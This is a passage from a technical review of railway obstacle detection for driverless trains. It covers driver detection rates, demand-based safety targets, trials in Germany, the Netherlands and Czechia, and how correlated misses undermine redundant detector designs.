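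If the assumptions were right, the first three ratios would be equal. Chance could easily explain the differences between them in 611 accidents, so the data don't contradict the assumptions, but other facts do. The study set its threshold for a curve at a radius of 10 km. Over 600 m, a curve that gentle strays less than 5 m from a straight line of sight, so in open country the driver can see right along it. Slow trains can also stop within the reach of their headlights. Both points suggest that drivers avoid more than 28%. But if animals stray onto the line mostly at night, drivers account for only part of the daytime shortage, and the true figure is lower.

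Even if the 28% were exact, it would not measure how well drivers watch the track, because the study counts a driver as successful only when the train stops short of the obstacle. The other 72% includes cases where the driver overlooked a visible obstacle, noticed it too late to stop, or faced one that appeared too late for any train to stop. Braking could not have prevented many of the accidents. The categories include rocks that fall on a moving train and stones thrown at it, and the three most common are wild animals, trees and people on the track, some of them suicidal.

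The records don't show how many obstacles on straight track in daylight appeared too late for any train to stop, so they fit different estimates of how well drivers did. If half appeared too late, drivers avoided 57% of the rest. If 70% did, they avoided 95% of the rest.

The detection distances given earlier suggest that the limits of eyesight explain much of the remainder. At 100 km/h, a train needs more than twice the distance at which drivers typically notice a person to stop, so even a perfectly attentive driver would hit most people on the track. The 0.1–0.9% error probability covers only obstacles that are already plainly visible, so both it and the 72% figure can be correct.

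Any target expressed per demand depends on how a demand is defined. If every object that the train hits counts, a 1% failure rate is physically impossible. If only objects within the sensor's range count, a system with a short range faces fewer demands and may look better than one with a long range. A fairer definition would depend on the line and the train rather than on the sensor. For example, it could count every obstacle that is in view, within the ODD, while the train still has room to stop.

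### How often does a train meet an obstacle?

The rate of one encounter in 10,000 hours is an illustrative assumption, but Lahneche and colleagues give enough information to check it roughly. Their region has about 700 train trips a day, which they assume last 1.5 hours each. That makes roughly 800,000 train-hours over the period and one recorded accident every 870 hours. The three most common categories each occurred once every one or two years per train. The study assumes each train runs 7.5 hours a day, so a train hits a person on the open track about once every 2,700 to 5,500 hours.

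Those are collisions, including suicides and others that no train could have avoided. If about two in five encounters with people were avoidable, the rate would be near one in 10,000 hours. If only one in 25 were, it would be nearer one in 100,000. The answer shifts accordingly:

| One avoidable encounter in | Dangerous failures per hour if the system misses 1% | Misses allowed by a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour |
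|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01% |
| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
| 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 1% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10% |

The same detector can thus meet the target on a quiet, fenced line and miss it by a factor of 100 on a line through a town. This is a good reason to set a separate target for each line, and Braband and colleagues suggest refining their results for defined areas.

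The table also shows the effect of leaving trespassers and suicides out of the encounter rate. If they made up nine in ten avoidable encounters, excluding them would move the calculation down a row and permit ten times as many misses, although the same people would still be on the track. The law may allow a railway to treat those deaths as somebody else's responsibility, but a railway that excludes them should at least say so when it reports the figure.

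In the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied, trains run about 380,000 hours a year. If there were one avoidable encounter every 10,000 hours, there would be 38 a year, and a system that missed 1% of them would fail about once every two and a half years. A later section discusses whether several imperfect detectors can together reach such a rate.

### The horn, the brake and needless stops

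Counting encounters as hits or misses has another weakness. A system that detects a car 100 m ahead has not missed it, but has not prevented the collision either. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, works through the case of a train that approaches a stranded car at 130 km/h. The train brakes at 1 m/s² without delay and sounds its horn at once, and the car's driver can hear the horn from 350 m. Tagiew's formula gives these results:

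| Car detected at | Speed at impact | Time between hearing the horn and impact |
|---|---|---|
| 652 m | Train just stops | – |
| 500 m | 63 km/h | 14 s |
| 350 m | 88 km/h | 12 s |
| 200 m | 108 km/h | 6 s |
| 100 m | 120 km/h | 3 s |

A German standard assumes that a train hitting a car at more than 40 km/h kills the car's driver. To slow below that speed before impact, the train would have to detect the car from about 590 m away. But even if it detects the car from 350 m, the driver still has 12 seconds to get out.

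Tagiew therefore proposes to measure the distance at which a system has detected a given percentage of obstacles, and to plot it against the number of false alarms per hour. Changing the detection threshold improves one at the expense of the other, so each system traces a curve. This is much closer to what a railway needs to know than average precision, which scores single images and does not measure how late a detection comes.

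With X at 50, the metric gives the median detection distance, so a system could score well while never detecting half of the obstacles. A target of 1% failure on demand corresponds to X = 99 at whatever distance the train needs, and demonstrating that takes several hundred encounters with obstacles.

For false alarms, Tagiew adopts a limit of 10⁻⁴ needless emergency stops per hour from an earlier German project, and suggests a limit of 10⁻² needless uses of the horn per hour. One needless stop in 10,000 hours is a strict requirement, since at ten images a second it allows only one false alarm that triggers the brakes per 360 million images. The region described above would still have about 38 needless emergency stops a year, the same as the number of avoidable encounters at the rate assumed earlier. The horn would sound needlessly about ten times a day across the region.

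Many main-line trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped completely, so applying it needlessly holds up the trains behind and can damage the vehicle. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding needless stops among the safety goals, alongside detecting people. Sounding the horn delays nobody, so a designer can allow it on weaker evidence than braking requires. As noted earlier, the horn may also help a pedestrian more than the brakes do.

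Tagiew goes further and calls avoiding needless stops the primary goal, with timely detection second. This is a fair description of the engineering, because obstacles are so rare that almost every image contains none and can only produce a false alarm. But it is a doubtful rule for setting targets. If a railway fixed its false-alarm limit first and accepted whatever detection distance resulted, the number of people its trains hit would depend on how much delay it was willing to tolerate.

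### Is the driver the right yardstick?

One argument for comparing obstacle detection with a driver is that the public already accepts the risk of trains with drivers. A system that does at least as well in every respect would leave nobody worse off. The comparison also guards against impossible demands, such as stopping for a person who steps out 50 m ahead. Lahneche and colleagues conclude from their own figures that, since drivers cannot avoid every collision, expectations of driverless trains should be reasonable too.

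But nobody has measured the driver well. The dataset that Tagiew and Balaji describe contains 711 reactions from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes appeared about 800 m ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. In one simulator, a run of about 35 minutes typically contained eight cubes. Drivers who expect a cube every few minutes are likely to be far more alert than drivers who meet a person once in several thousand hours. Neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives how many cubes the drivers missed. Somebody would have to derive the probability of failure on demand from the raw data, which the dataset includes, or run more experiments to measure it.

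An average can also hide an unacceptable pattern of failures. A system with long-range sensors might match the driver's 28% by stopping for distant cars that no driver could make out, and still overlook one person in twenty standing in plain view. Every train with the same software will also tend to overlook the same person, whereas drivers differ. It would be better to compare the system with drivers encounter by encounter. Where a driver would almost certainly see the obstacle in time, the system should fail no more often than the 0.1–0.9% estimated for drivers. Extra range at night or on fast lines would then improve safety, but could not offset misses at close range.

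In July 2025 the German standards institute DIN (2025) published DIN SPEC 91516, a free document on measuring the performance of train drivers and of the systems that would replace them. Its table of contents lists failures per demand and per hour, reaction time, distance to the obstacle and the rate of avoided accidents, along with sample measurements for each major task. It does not set the values that a driverless train must reach for approval. A consortium wrote the specification under a DIN procedure that does not require all interested parties to take part, and Tagiew and Balaji hope it will become a full standard.

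Even then, the comparison would be incomplete, because neither the simulator study nor the accident analysis counted how often drivers brake for harmless things such as a shadow or a plastic bag. Without that number, a railway can say how many people a driver would have seen, but not how many needless stops it should tolerate from a machine that detects as many people.

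## What do today's driverless trains and railway sensors rely on?

Most driverless railways still rely on keeping people off the track. Washington's metro hopes to run its Red Line with nobody in the cab as early as 2033, and its nearly $1 billion plan includes barriers to keep passengers off the tracks (ABC News, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, 2026). One exception is in Australia, where the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless 2.4 km freight trains on a network that is not closed off like a metro (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, 2026). On European main lines, driverless running is still being tested, and the trials differ in how much they rely on machine learning.

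### AutomatedTrain: braking for anything on the track

AutomatedTrain was a German research project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42.6 million of federal funding. Its nine partners, including Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, wanted to move empty trains between their overnight sidings and the first station of the day. Drivers make these trips on sight, meaning they go slowly enough to stop before any obstacle they notice.

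The published concept keeps the task simple. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), a summary by the German rail sector's digitalisation initiative, sets a maximum speed of 40 km/h and excludes passengers and level crossings. It also assumes that ETCS is in full supervision, the mode that gives the protection described earlier. ETCS keeps trains apart, so the detector does not have to. Without level crossings there is no road traffic to interpret, and without passengers nobody can fall if the train brakes hard after mistaking a shadow for an obstacle.

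Within these limits, no safety function depends on machine learning. The train reacts to all objects on the track in the same way, and the system does not try to classify them. The designers chose this approach partly because current railway software standards make it very hard to justify machine learning in a safety function.

Detecting objects without classifying them requires sensors that measure shape and distance directly. Both the project's trains carry lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors, and colour and infrared cameras. The lidars cover the whole area that the train must monitor, and the ultrasonic sensors cover the space just in front of a standing train. The cameras are mainly for later functions that have to tell objects apart or work at higher speeds. To check the layout, engineers simulated the laser beams and tested whether an object of minimum size would return enough points from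 every position ahead of the train.

The designers therefore had to choose a minimum size instead of a list of object classes. They derived size categories from records of past incidents and from the European standard for how well trains withstand collisions. A minimum size is much easier to specify than every kind of object that might fall on a railway, but the train may run over anything smaller.

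### Four zones

The train's reaction depends on where the object is and, beside the track, on whether it is moving.

| Zone | What is there | Horn | Brake | Required integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person or object on the train's path, within emergency braking distance | Yes | Emergency | SIL 1 |
| 2 | A person beside the path, moving towards it | Yes | Service | Basic integrity |
| 3 | A person or object on the path, beyond emergency braking distance | Yes | Service | Not safety-relevant |
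| 4 | An unauthorised person beside the path or farther away | No | None | Not safety-relevant |

Basic integrity is the grade below SIL 1. The service brake is the ordinary brake, which ATO controls. In all four cases, the train also sends a report to the control centre.

If a person is standing on the track well ahead, in zone 3, the train sounds its horn and ATO begins to brake towards a point short of the person. The zone is long enough for somebody to walk off the track after hearing the horn, and at 40 km/h each extra second of warning adds 11 m to it. If the person is still there when the train comes within emergency braking distance (zone 1), the emergency brake stops the train. The command goes straight to the vehicle's control system because sending it through ETCS would take longer and would mean changing and reapproving SIL 4 equipment.

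Only zone 1 has a SIL because it is the last chance to stop. If the system misses a person in zone 3, that person gets no early warning, but the train can still stop if the system detects them in zone 1. This works well at 40 km/h, where zone 1 is only about 110 m long under the braking assumptions used earlier. At 100 km/h, it would be more than 600 m long, beyond the range of most lidars.

Zone 2 has no classifier either. The software looks for anything the size of a person able to walk that is clearly moving towards the track, so a large deer triggers the horn and brake just as a person would. The designers allow machine learning where a mistake could not cause a missed stop. For example, it might recognise a high-visibility vest so that the report to the control centre distinguishes a track worker from an intruder.

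### The map and the restart

The train carries a digital map of the fixed objects along the line. Its software compares detected objects with the map and ignores those that are part of the infrastructure, which prevents many needless stops.

The map also helps with one of the failures described earlier, where a closed-set detector labels a fallen crane boom as a catenary pole. A system that uses the map can reject that label, because the map shows no pole across the rails. But this check requires the map and the train's position to be accurate. If the position is half a metre off, the software might mistake an obstacle next to a mapped structure for the structure itself. If something has been built close to the track since the last survey, the train may stop for it until somebody updates the map.

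After stopping for an obstacle, the train does not restart by itself. An object can disappear from the sensors' view because it has moved away or because it is under the coupler. To restart safely, the system would have to establish that the train did not hit the object and that nothing is hidden in front of the wheels, and it cannot yet do either. It therefore sends the control centre the train's position, what it detected and how it reacted, and a person there releases the train or cancels the trip. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's summary, human assessment is currently quicker and more reliable than the technical system's. In doubtful cases, somebody presumably still has to walk to the train and look.

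### Did the demonstrated train follow the concept?

The partners presented the results in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). A Siemens Mireo regional train had prepared itself for service and driven from its siding to a platform at a test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath. Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* calls the trip driverless, but a safety driver was on board. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's visitor handbook, *AutomatedTrain* (2026), also lists a protected environment, track with ETCS and a top speed of 40 km/h as conditions.

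The train thus kept to the concept's operating limits, and the reactions in the handbook (horn, brakes and a message to the control centre) match the zones. It is unconfirmed whether the train also kept machine learning out of the emergency brake. Siemens attributes the detection to "state-of-the-art sensor systems" that use a digital map and precise positioning, but does not describe the algorithms. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's project web page, *AutomatedTrain*, lists software to "detect and classify objects and obstacles" among the project's goals. The concept allows a classifier for reports, so using one would break the rule only if its output could prevent or delay an emergency stop.

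The published accounts also don't report how many obstacles the tests included, at what distances the train detected them or how often it stopped needlessly. They are good evidence that the parts work together, but they don't show how often the system fails.

Two other assurances are limited in scope. TÜV Süd, an independent assessor, examined the project's work on the first five phases of the railway safety lifecycle, from the concept to the system architecture, all of which come before anyone builds the detector. Siemens also says that its onboard safety platform, AVVO, puts the train into a safe state after any malfunction, but when the software misjudges a scene, there may be no malfunction for AVVO to detect.

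The project's second train may be more informative about unfamiliar scenes. It ran on the Stuttgart S-Bahn with almost the same sensors but different software, made by Bosch. The software ran in shadow mode, where it processed the sensor data but could not control the train, and the driver remained responsible for the track. A railway can use such runs to count how often the software would have braked unnecessarily. Counting missed obstacles is harder, because someone has to identify them by other means.

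### A four-class detector on a Dutch main line

A Dutch trial gave machine learning a much larger role. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified passenger train that made 49 automatic runs between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The trial was part of R2DATO, the EU's research project on train automation. The runs covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, without passengers but among ordinary traffic, in daylight and mostly dry weather. A safety driver, a test supervisor and a test leader were on board, and in some tests a remote driver in Utrecht could stop the train and take over.

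A neural network searched the images from a pair of cameras for people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. The software used the paired images to calculate each object's distance, and a second learned model estimated the course of the track as far as the next switch. The train stopped for an object on the track or within 0.5 m of it, and slowed for one within 1.5 m.

This is a closed-set detector, and none of its four classes covers a rock, a pallet or a fallen crane. The team had also tried grouping lidar points into solid objects without any learning, which showed promise while the train stood in a depot. But they left the lidar out of the moving tests because the equipment was less reliable and the method less proven. Those tests therefore lacked the only component that might have detected an object outside the trained classes.

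| | AutomatedTrain concept | Dutch trial |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an obstacle | Any object above a minimum size | Four trained classes |
| Main sensors for braking | Lidar, radar and ultrasound | A pair of cameras |
| Person standing still beside the track | No braking | Train slows if the person is within 1.5 m |
| After the obstacle disappears | Control centre must release the train | Software lifts the restriction after a delay |
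| Top speed | 40 km/h | 80 km/h or more |

The difference in restarting matters most when the detector is wrong. In the Dutch system, the software keeps a restriction in place for some time after an obstacle disappears, then lifts it. If a person collapsed in front of the train and fell below the cameras' view, the software would also drop them from its list of obstacles, and the train might then start moving.

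In good visibility, the cameras reliably detected a person at up to 50 m and a train or buffer stop at up to 70 m. With the lidar and a telephoto camera, these distances rose to 70 m and 90 m. Braakman and colleagues calculate that a train travelling at 34 km/h can stop within 50 m, assuming a reaction time of 1 second and full braking at 1.1 m/s², but it would stop right at the person. The trial required trains to stop at least 15 m short, which lowers the maximum speed to about 28 km/h.

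The train ran much faster than this on the main line. The report gives its top speed as 80 km/h in one place and up to 125 km/h in others. Even at 80 km/h, a train that detected a person 50 m ahead would still be going about 75 km/h when it reached them. The safety driver, not the detector, was therefore protecting the open track. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h there. At that speed the 8 km trip would take 16 minutes without stops, compared with 9 to 13 minutes in the trial.

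In the less demanding obstacle tests, the team drove towards a mannequin on a yard track at 20 km/h, at least ten times, in daylight and dry weather. Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles, although early integration faults had forced the safety driver to step in as the train approached some. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that failed one time in ten would still have about a 35% chance of passing ten such runs. The mannequin also wore a reflective vest. Such vests helped human drivers in the German experiments described earlier, so someone in dark clothing may well be harder for the cameras to detect too.

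On single images the network missed objects, mostly distant ones, people in crowds and groups of parked vehicles. The team trained it on 8,835 images and checked it on 600, all from the trial's own recordings, so a good score on those 600 is weak evidence of how well it would perform on a different line or in a different season.

False alarms were mostly caused by people standing near the platform edge but behind the safety line, and by trains on the next track in a curve. These alarms often slowed the train in stations. The trial also had problems unrelated to vision. Maintenance work changed the track, so the team had to keep correcting its infrastructure data, and the train sometimes lost its position or failed to resume automatic driving after the intermediate stop. The team deliberately left out equipment failures and emergencies.

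### The Czech regional line

A third project planned to test a wider range of situations. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2025) describes a demonstrator on the line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov in Czechia. The signalling company AŽD provided the line and an experimental vehicle called EDITA, and Alstom, Faiveley and Indra contributed equipment. The tests were to cover the reaction to an obstacle, livestock wandering near the track, use of the horn, long-range recognition of signals, and speed limits on the approach to an unprotected level crossing. A remote driver would be able to log in to the train, monitor it and take control.

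Where several companies supplied the same kind of component, the partners wanted to swap one for another. Swapping could be a useful test of perception. If two suppliers' modules reacted differently to the same obstacle, such as a cow, the partners would learn about both modules and about gaps in the specification.

Europe's Rail's *FP2* page for R2DATO summarises a paper that prepares the 2026 demonstration campaign. Both documents describe plans rather than results, so they give no detection rates or failures to compare with the Dutch ones. The same page reports that the Italian state railway group tested obstacle detection on a hybrid train at a facility in Bologna, but gives no figures.

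### Sensing that the train has struck something

AutomatedTrain's restart problem comes partly from the difficulty of telling whether the train has hit the obstacle. A driver would usually feel or hear the collision, and existing substitutes for those senses are crude. Nuremberg's driverless metro has a bracket just above the rails that folds back when it hits something, much like the bar on the Taichung train. The bracket detects an impact but can't identify what caused it. Another system uses an acceleration sensor on the front of the train and sends images to a control centre, where a person judges the collision. This system can hardly detect an object that passes under the wheels.

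Herrmann and colleagues tested whether sensors could detect when a wheel runs over an object. They fitted 42 sensors to an empty freight wagon weighing 24.5 t. Some measured acceleration at the wheel bearings, on the frame that holds the wheels and on the wagon body. Others were microphones, lasers pointing at the rail and instruments that measured how far parts of the wagon moved. A locomotive pushed the wagon up to 5, 10 or 15 km/h and released it to roll over objects fixed to the rail, including animal bones, roof tiles, birch sticks, strips of wood and steel pieces 6 to 30 mm high.

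Switches also shake a wagon, so the team recorded 96 events from ordinary running and compared them with the 60 objects. The team kept only the acceleration sensors. The microphones picked up other trains, and the lasers often reacted more strongly when no object was there, although they were the only sensors that might have detected an object before the wheel reached it.

Three methods used vibration to distinguish an object from ordinary running. Two of them calculated five measures of vibration for every tenth of a second, compared each with a threshold and took a majority vote. The simpler one averaged 85.3% accuracy, and the other, which also took account of speed, averaged 88.6%. The third, a neural network that used patterns in the same measures over time, averaged 99.6%. All three were most accurate with the sensors at the wheel bearings, where no springs dampen the shock.

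The network's reported accuracy is probably too high. The wagon ran over each object twice at each speed, and the team divided the recordings at random, so the network may have been trained on one run and tested on a nearly identical one. The 30% set aside for testing would be about 47 events. One error among 47 would give an accuracy of 97.9%, but the lowest reported for any sensor is 98.7%, so accuracy must have been calculated over something other than single test events. Herrmann and colleagues warn of overfitting and note that signals may differ at higher speeds.

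An acceptable false alarm rate is even harder to demonstrate. If a train crosses 20 switches an hour and the railway accepts the limit mentioned earlier of one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours, the system may mistake only one switch in 200,000 for an object. A comparison with 96 ordinary events is far too small to show that the system meets this limit.

Even a perfect driving-over detection system would detect a collision only after it had happened. It can stop the train from dragging a person along or running on with a damaged wheel, and it can get help sent sooner. It can also reveal an obstacle that the cameras and lidars missed, which shadow-mode tests struggle to do. But it may miss an object that the train pushes aside, because no wheel runs over it. Herrmann and colleagues note that a living being may be struck this way, so the system needs a separate sensor for impacts on the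 front of the train.

### Crossings, platforms, inspection and driver assistance

Learned vision has other uses on the railway, most of them less demanding. Its output is advisory if the railway is no worse protected when the software misses something than it would be without the software. If a train moves, or keeps moving, because the software found nothing, the output is safety-relevant, whatever the supplier calls it.

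| Use | Effect of the output | Status | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Warns the driver | Advisory | The driver |
| Remote-controlled depot moves | Points out obstacles to a remote driver | Advisory | The remote driver, low speed |
| Extra alarm at a level crossing | Warns of a blocked crossing | Advisory | Barriers, lights and existing detectors |
| Clearing a level crossing for a train | Allows the signal to clear | Safety-relevant | A second kind of sensor, or staff |
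| Monitoring platform edges and doors | Slows or holds the train | Safety-relevant if no staff check | Platform barriers, door sensors and locks |
| Track inspection | Marks possible defects for repair | Usually advisory | Inspectors and other measurements |

*Siemens entwickelt Kollisionswarnassistenten für Mainline* (Krutz and Last, 2021) describes a collision warning system that Siemens has offered for its trams since 2017 and planned to adapt for main lines. The system warns the driver, and brakes by itself if the driver can no longer react in time. If it misses an obstacle, the driver is no worse off than in an ordinary tram, provided that drivers do not come to rely on the warning. However, a false alarm can brake a tram full of standing passengers, who could fall.

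The follow-up to AutomatedTrain also keeps a person in charge. In *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025), Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn announce that remote drivers will move trains in depots over a 5G network, with learned obstacle detection as "a support system". They plan to test the detection on the Berlin S-Bahn in daily operation, and vehicle testing is due in 2028. A remote driver is a weaker backup than a driver in the cab, because the remote driver sees the track only through cameras, and glare or a dirty lens may affect both the driver and the software at the same time.

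At level crossings, a fixed sensor has large advantages over one on a train. It is always close to the area it monitors, sees the same background every day, and can report an obstacle while the train is still kilometres away. Some British crossings already use radar and laser scanners to confirm that the crossing is clear before the signal lets a train proceed. Cameras that use machine learning could add a description of the obstacle or detect something the scanners miss. But if cameras replaced the scanners and missed a wheelchair, the signal would let the train through. The Dutch test line has three crossings with automatic protection but no signals to guard them, so a blocked crossing would not have changed the train's movement authority. Braakman and colleagues suggest trackside detection for crossings and for curves where the train's own sensors have no clear view.

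The Dutch software slowed the train whenever somebody stood close to the platform edge. The safety driver was the backup, and a service without a safety driver would need a different backup. Washington's barriers would reduce the need to monitor the platform edge. Trains already have door edges that sense obstructions and a lock that prevents departure until every door has closed. A camera using machine learning might detect a thin strap or a coat that the door edges miss, and it is advisory as long as the existing lock can still prevent departure.

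Track inspection leaves more time to correct mistakes. Software marks likely cracks or missing fastenings in images of the track, and staff check them before ordering repairs. A false alarm wastes an inspector's time, but a missed defect stays in the track until another inspection or measurement finds it. If a railway used the software to justify fewer manual inspections, the software's output would become safety-relevant. Remote images can also help detect obstacles. In the project handbook, the engineering company IAV, an AutomatedTrain partner, lists a project to detect fallen trees from satellite data. Satellites pass only at intervals, so such a system may direct crews to a problem but cannot confirm that the track is clear for the next train.

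### What reacting to any object gains and costs

Of the approaches described here, reacting to any object deals best with the first row of the earlier table of unfamiliar scenes, an object of no trained class. A rock, a pallet and a crane boom all occupy space in the train's path, so the system can detect them even if nobody anticipated them. Detecting a person lying between the rails no longer depends on the poses in a training set. Mistaking a person for smoke also becomes harmless, because the train reacts to an object whatever its class. At Taichung, a lidar might well have registered the dust around the boom as an object and kept the train at the platform.

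The approach helps much less with the other rows. Rain on the sensor cover, snow and spray can hide a real object or look like one. The approach also does not cover dangers that are not objects, such as a flood washing away the ballast under the rails.

The main drawback is limited range, because only a few of a lidar's laser points fall on a distant object. The next table shows approximately how many points would fall on a person, using the 0.13-degree angular resolution of the lidar in the Dutch trial and the body sizes used earlier.

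| Distance | Person standing | Person lying, seen from the feet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 330 | 61 |
| 50 m | 53 | 10 |
| 100 m | 13 | 2 |
| 300 m | 1–2 | Usually none |

Two lidar points at 100 m could be a person, a tuft of grass or a few drops of rain. If the train brakes for them, it will stop needlessly very often. If it waits for more points, it detects the person later and must run more slowly. A classifier could dismiss the grass, but then the person's safety would depend on the classifier. Better lidars detect objects from farther away, but the train must still either brake for a few points or wait for more.

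This trade-off works well in a yard, where trains already run slowly and a needless stop delays nobody on board. But each needless stop blocks the track until the control centre releases the train, so their frequency still matters. The Dutch trial's 9 hours and 45 minutes of running is far too little to measure it. To show with reasonable confidence that a train makes no more than one needless stop in 10,000 hours, it would have to run for about 30,000 hours without any.

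Short sensor range is a much greater limitation on open track. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Sensors for Environmental Perception*, ordinary long-range cameras reach about 300 to 550 m. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a train can stop within 550 m only if it is travelling at about 95 km/h or less. At those distances a camera can still provide useful detail when the lidar returns almost nothing. A designer could therefore let a learned detector sound the horn early and reserve the emergency brake for solid objects at close range. But a train that relied on the lidar alone to stop would still have to run at yard speeds, unless the learned detector could also take on part of the safety function.

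## Can several imperfect detectors make a safe one?

A learned detector is unlikely to be reliable enough to control the emergency brake alone. Thomas and Conrad expect careful development to bring a single learned component to basic integrity, or perhaps slightly higher. They look to the design of the whole system to make up the difference. The usual remedy is redundancy. If one detector misses a person, another may still find them, and if their misses are unrelated, the chance that all of them miss the same person falls quickly as detectors are added.

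In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) apply this idea to a driverless freight train running at up to 120 km/h. They conclude that the train could meet a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour using only cameras, even if each detector misses 4% of obstacles.

### Six channels, any of which can stop the train

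Their design starts with a module of two channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the two do not communicate. One runs a neural network and the other runs conventional image processing with hand-written rules, though the design also allows two differently trained networks. A voter compares the results. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the voter, and if they report different distances, it passes on the shorter one. If the channels disagree for long, it also reports a fault.

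The train carries three such modules, each with a differently trained network and different image-processing software. A further voter brakes the train unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. Any one of the six channels can therefore stop the train, and an obstacle goes unnoticed only if all six miss it.

The usual shorthand for such designs can mislead. Gleirscher and colleagues call a module "2oo2" (two out of two) because both channels must agree before the train may treat the track as clear. Other engineers would call the same module "1oo2" (one out of two) because one channel is enough to report an obstacle.

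### How the calculation reaches its hazard rate

The analysis begins with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the faults that could cause it. Here the event is the system reporting "no obstacle" when one is present. This can happen if the channels disagree and a momentary hardware fault makes the voter ignore the disagreement. It can also happen if both cameras or both detection programs fail at the same time.

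Gleirscher and colleagues next represent one module as a Markov model, which lists the states the module can be in and the rate at which it moves between them. In each cycle, both channels take an image, interpret it and pass on a result, and then the voter decides. A program called a model checker calculates the probability of ending in a state where the module has missed the obstacle without reporting a fault. They left the two channels' miss probabilities as symbols, so the result is a formula into which better figures can be substituted when they become available.

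According to their results, camera and voter faults hardly matter. A module's miss probability is roughly the product of the miss probabilities of its two channels, which gives the following chain:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | Assumed from published results | Misses 4% |
| One module | 0.04 × 0.04 | Misses 0.16% |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ | Miss about 4 in a billion |
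| Hazard rate | Two demands per 24 hours | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The result is about 300 times better than the target. The paper gives a single module's failure rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the final figure.

The calculation depends on several conditions. The train must meet an obstacle or degraded images no more than twice a day, and developers must build the software to SIL 4, so that the analysis can leave out ordinary programming errors. The 4% figure comes from reports on image classification, but the calculation uses it as the chance of missing an obstacle altogether. Above all, the channels' misses must be independent. The model draws each channel's misses separately, so the researchers have assumed independence and cannot use the model to confirm it.

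The European standard for railway signalling electronics accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this limit and use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, to extend the argument to learned detectors.

### Where the limit of 120 km/h comes from

In their 2022 technical report *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska judge that freight trains, metros and trams with two-channel perception could be certified, but high-speed passenger trains could not. In all these trains, conventional software would still enforce the movement authority and apply the brakes, so only perception would need a new kind of evidence. The researchers rule out high-speed trains because they know of no technology that detects obstacles reliably above 120 km/h, a figure they cite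 from the review by Ristić-Durrant and colleagues.

The review describes a German test vehicle with a top speed of 120 km/h, whose cameras and lidar had a range of up to 400 m. Its specification required it to detect "with high probability" anything it would reach within ten seconds but, according to the review, did not explicitly consider braking distance. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a train needs about 860 m to stop from 120 km/h. With 400 m of warning, it would hit the obstacle at about 90 km/h.

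A heavy freight train would do worse. Ristić-Durrant and colleagues put the stopping distance of a train pulling 2,000 t at 80 km/h at roughly 700 m, and the same deceleration implies about 1,500 m from 120 km/h. With 400 m of warning, such a train could stop only from about 60 km/h, so the limit in the Bremen analysis is about twice what this evidence supports.

The case for trams is much stronger. German rules require an emergency deceleration of 2.73 m/s². At that rate, a tram travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 63 m, including the distance it covers during a 2-second reaction time. Even a simple pair of cameras can cover that distance.

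Freight trains also get a more lenient target than passenger trains might, on the grounds that a collision endangers fewer people. This holds only for people on board. Most of those who die in European railway accidents are on the track or at a level crossing, and a freight train is no less dangerous to them.

### What happens when misses coincide

Correlation measures how far two channels tend to miss the same obstacles. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each channel misses a share p of obstacles and the correlation is ρ, then:

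share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Two channels that each miss 10% of obstacles jointly miss 1% if they are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.2, they jointly miss 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.8%. At that correlation, if both channels have the same miss rate, the second misses at least a fifth of the obstacles the first misses, however low that rate is.

Two channels' misses can be correlated even if nothing connects the channels. Suppose 5% of obstacles are unfamiliar to both, and the channels miss obstacles independently within each group in the table.

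| Obstacles | Share of all obstacles | Each channel misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | 68% | 46% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 2.8% |

The overall correlation is again 0.2, and the few unfamiliar obstacles account for more than four-fifths of the joint misses. Software engineers have known about this effect for decades. As *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that separately written programs do not fail independently, and Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier that this happens because some inputs are hard for every version.

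The next table applies this to the Bremen design, keeping its 4% miss rate and two demands a day.

| Relation between the misses | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| All six channels independent | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Correlation of 0.2 inside each module, modules independent | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Correlation of 0.6 inside each module, modules independent | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Independent, except that all six miss one demand in 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

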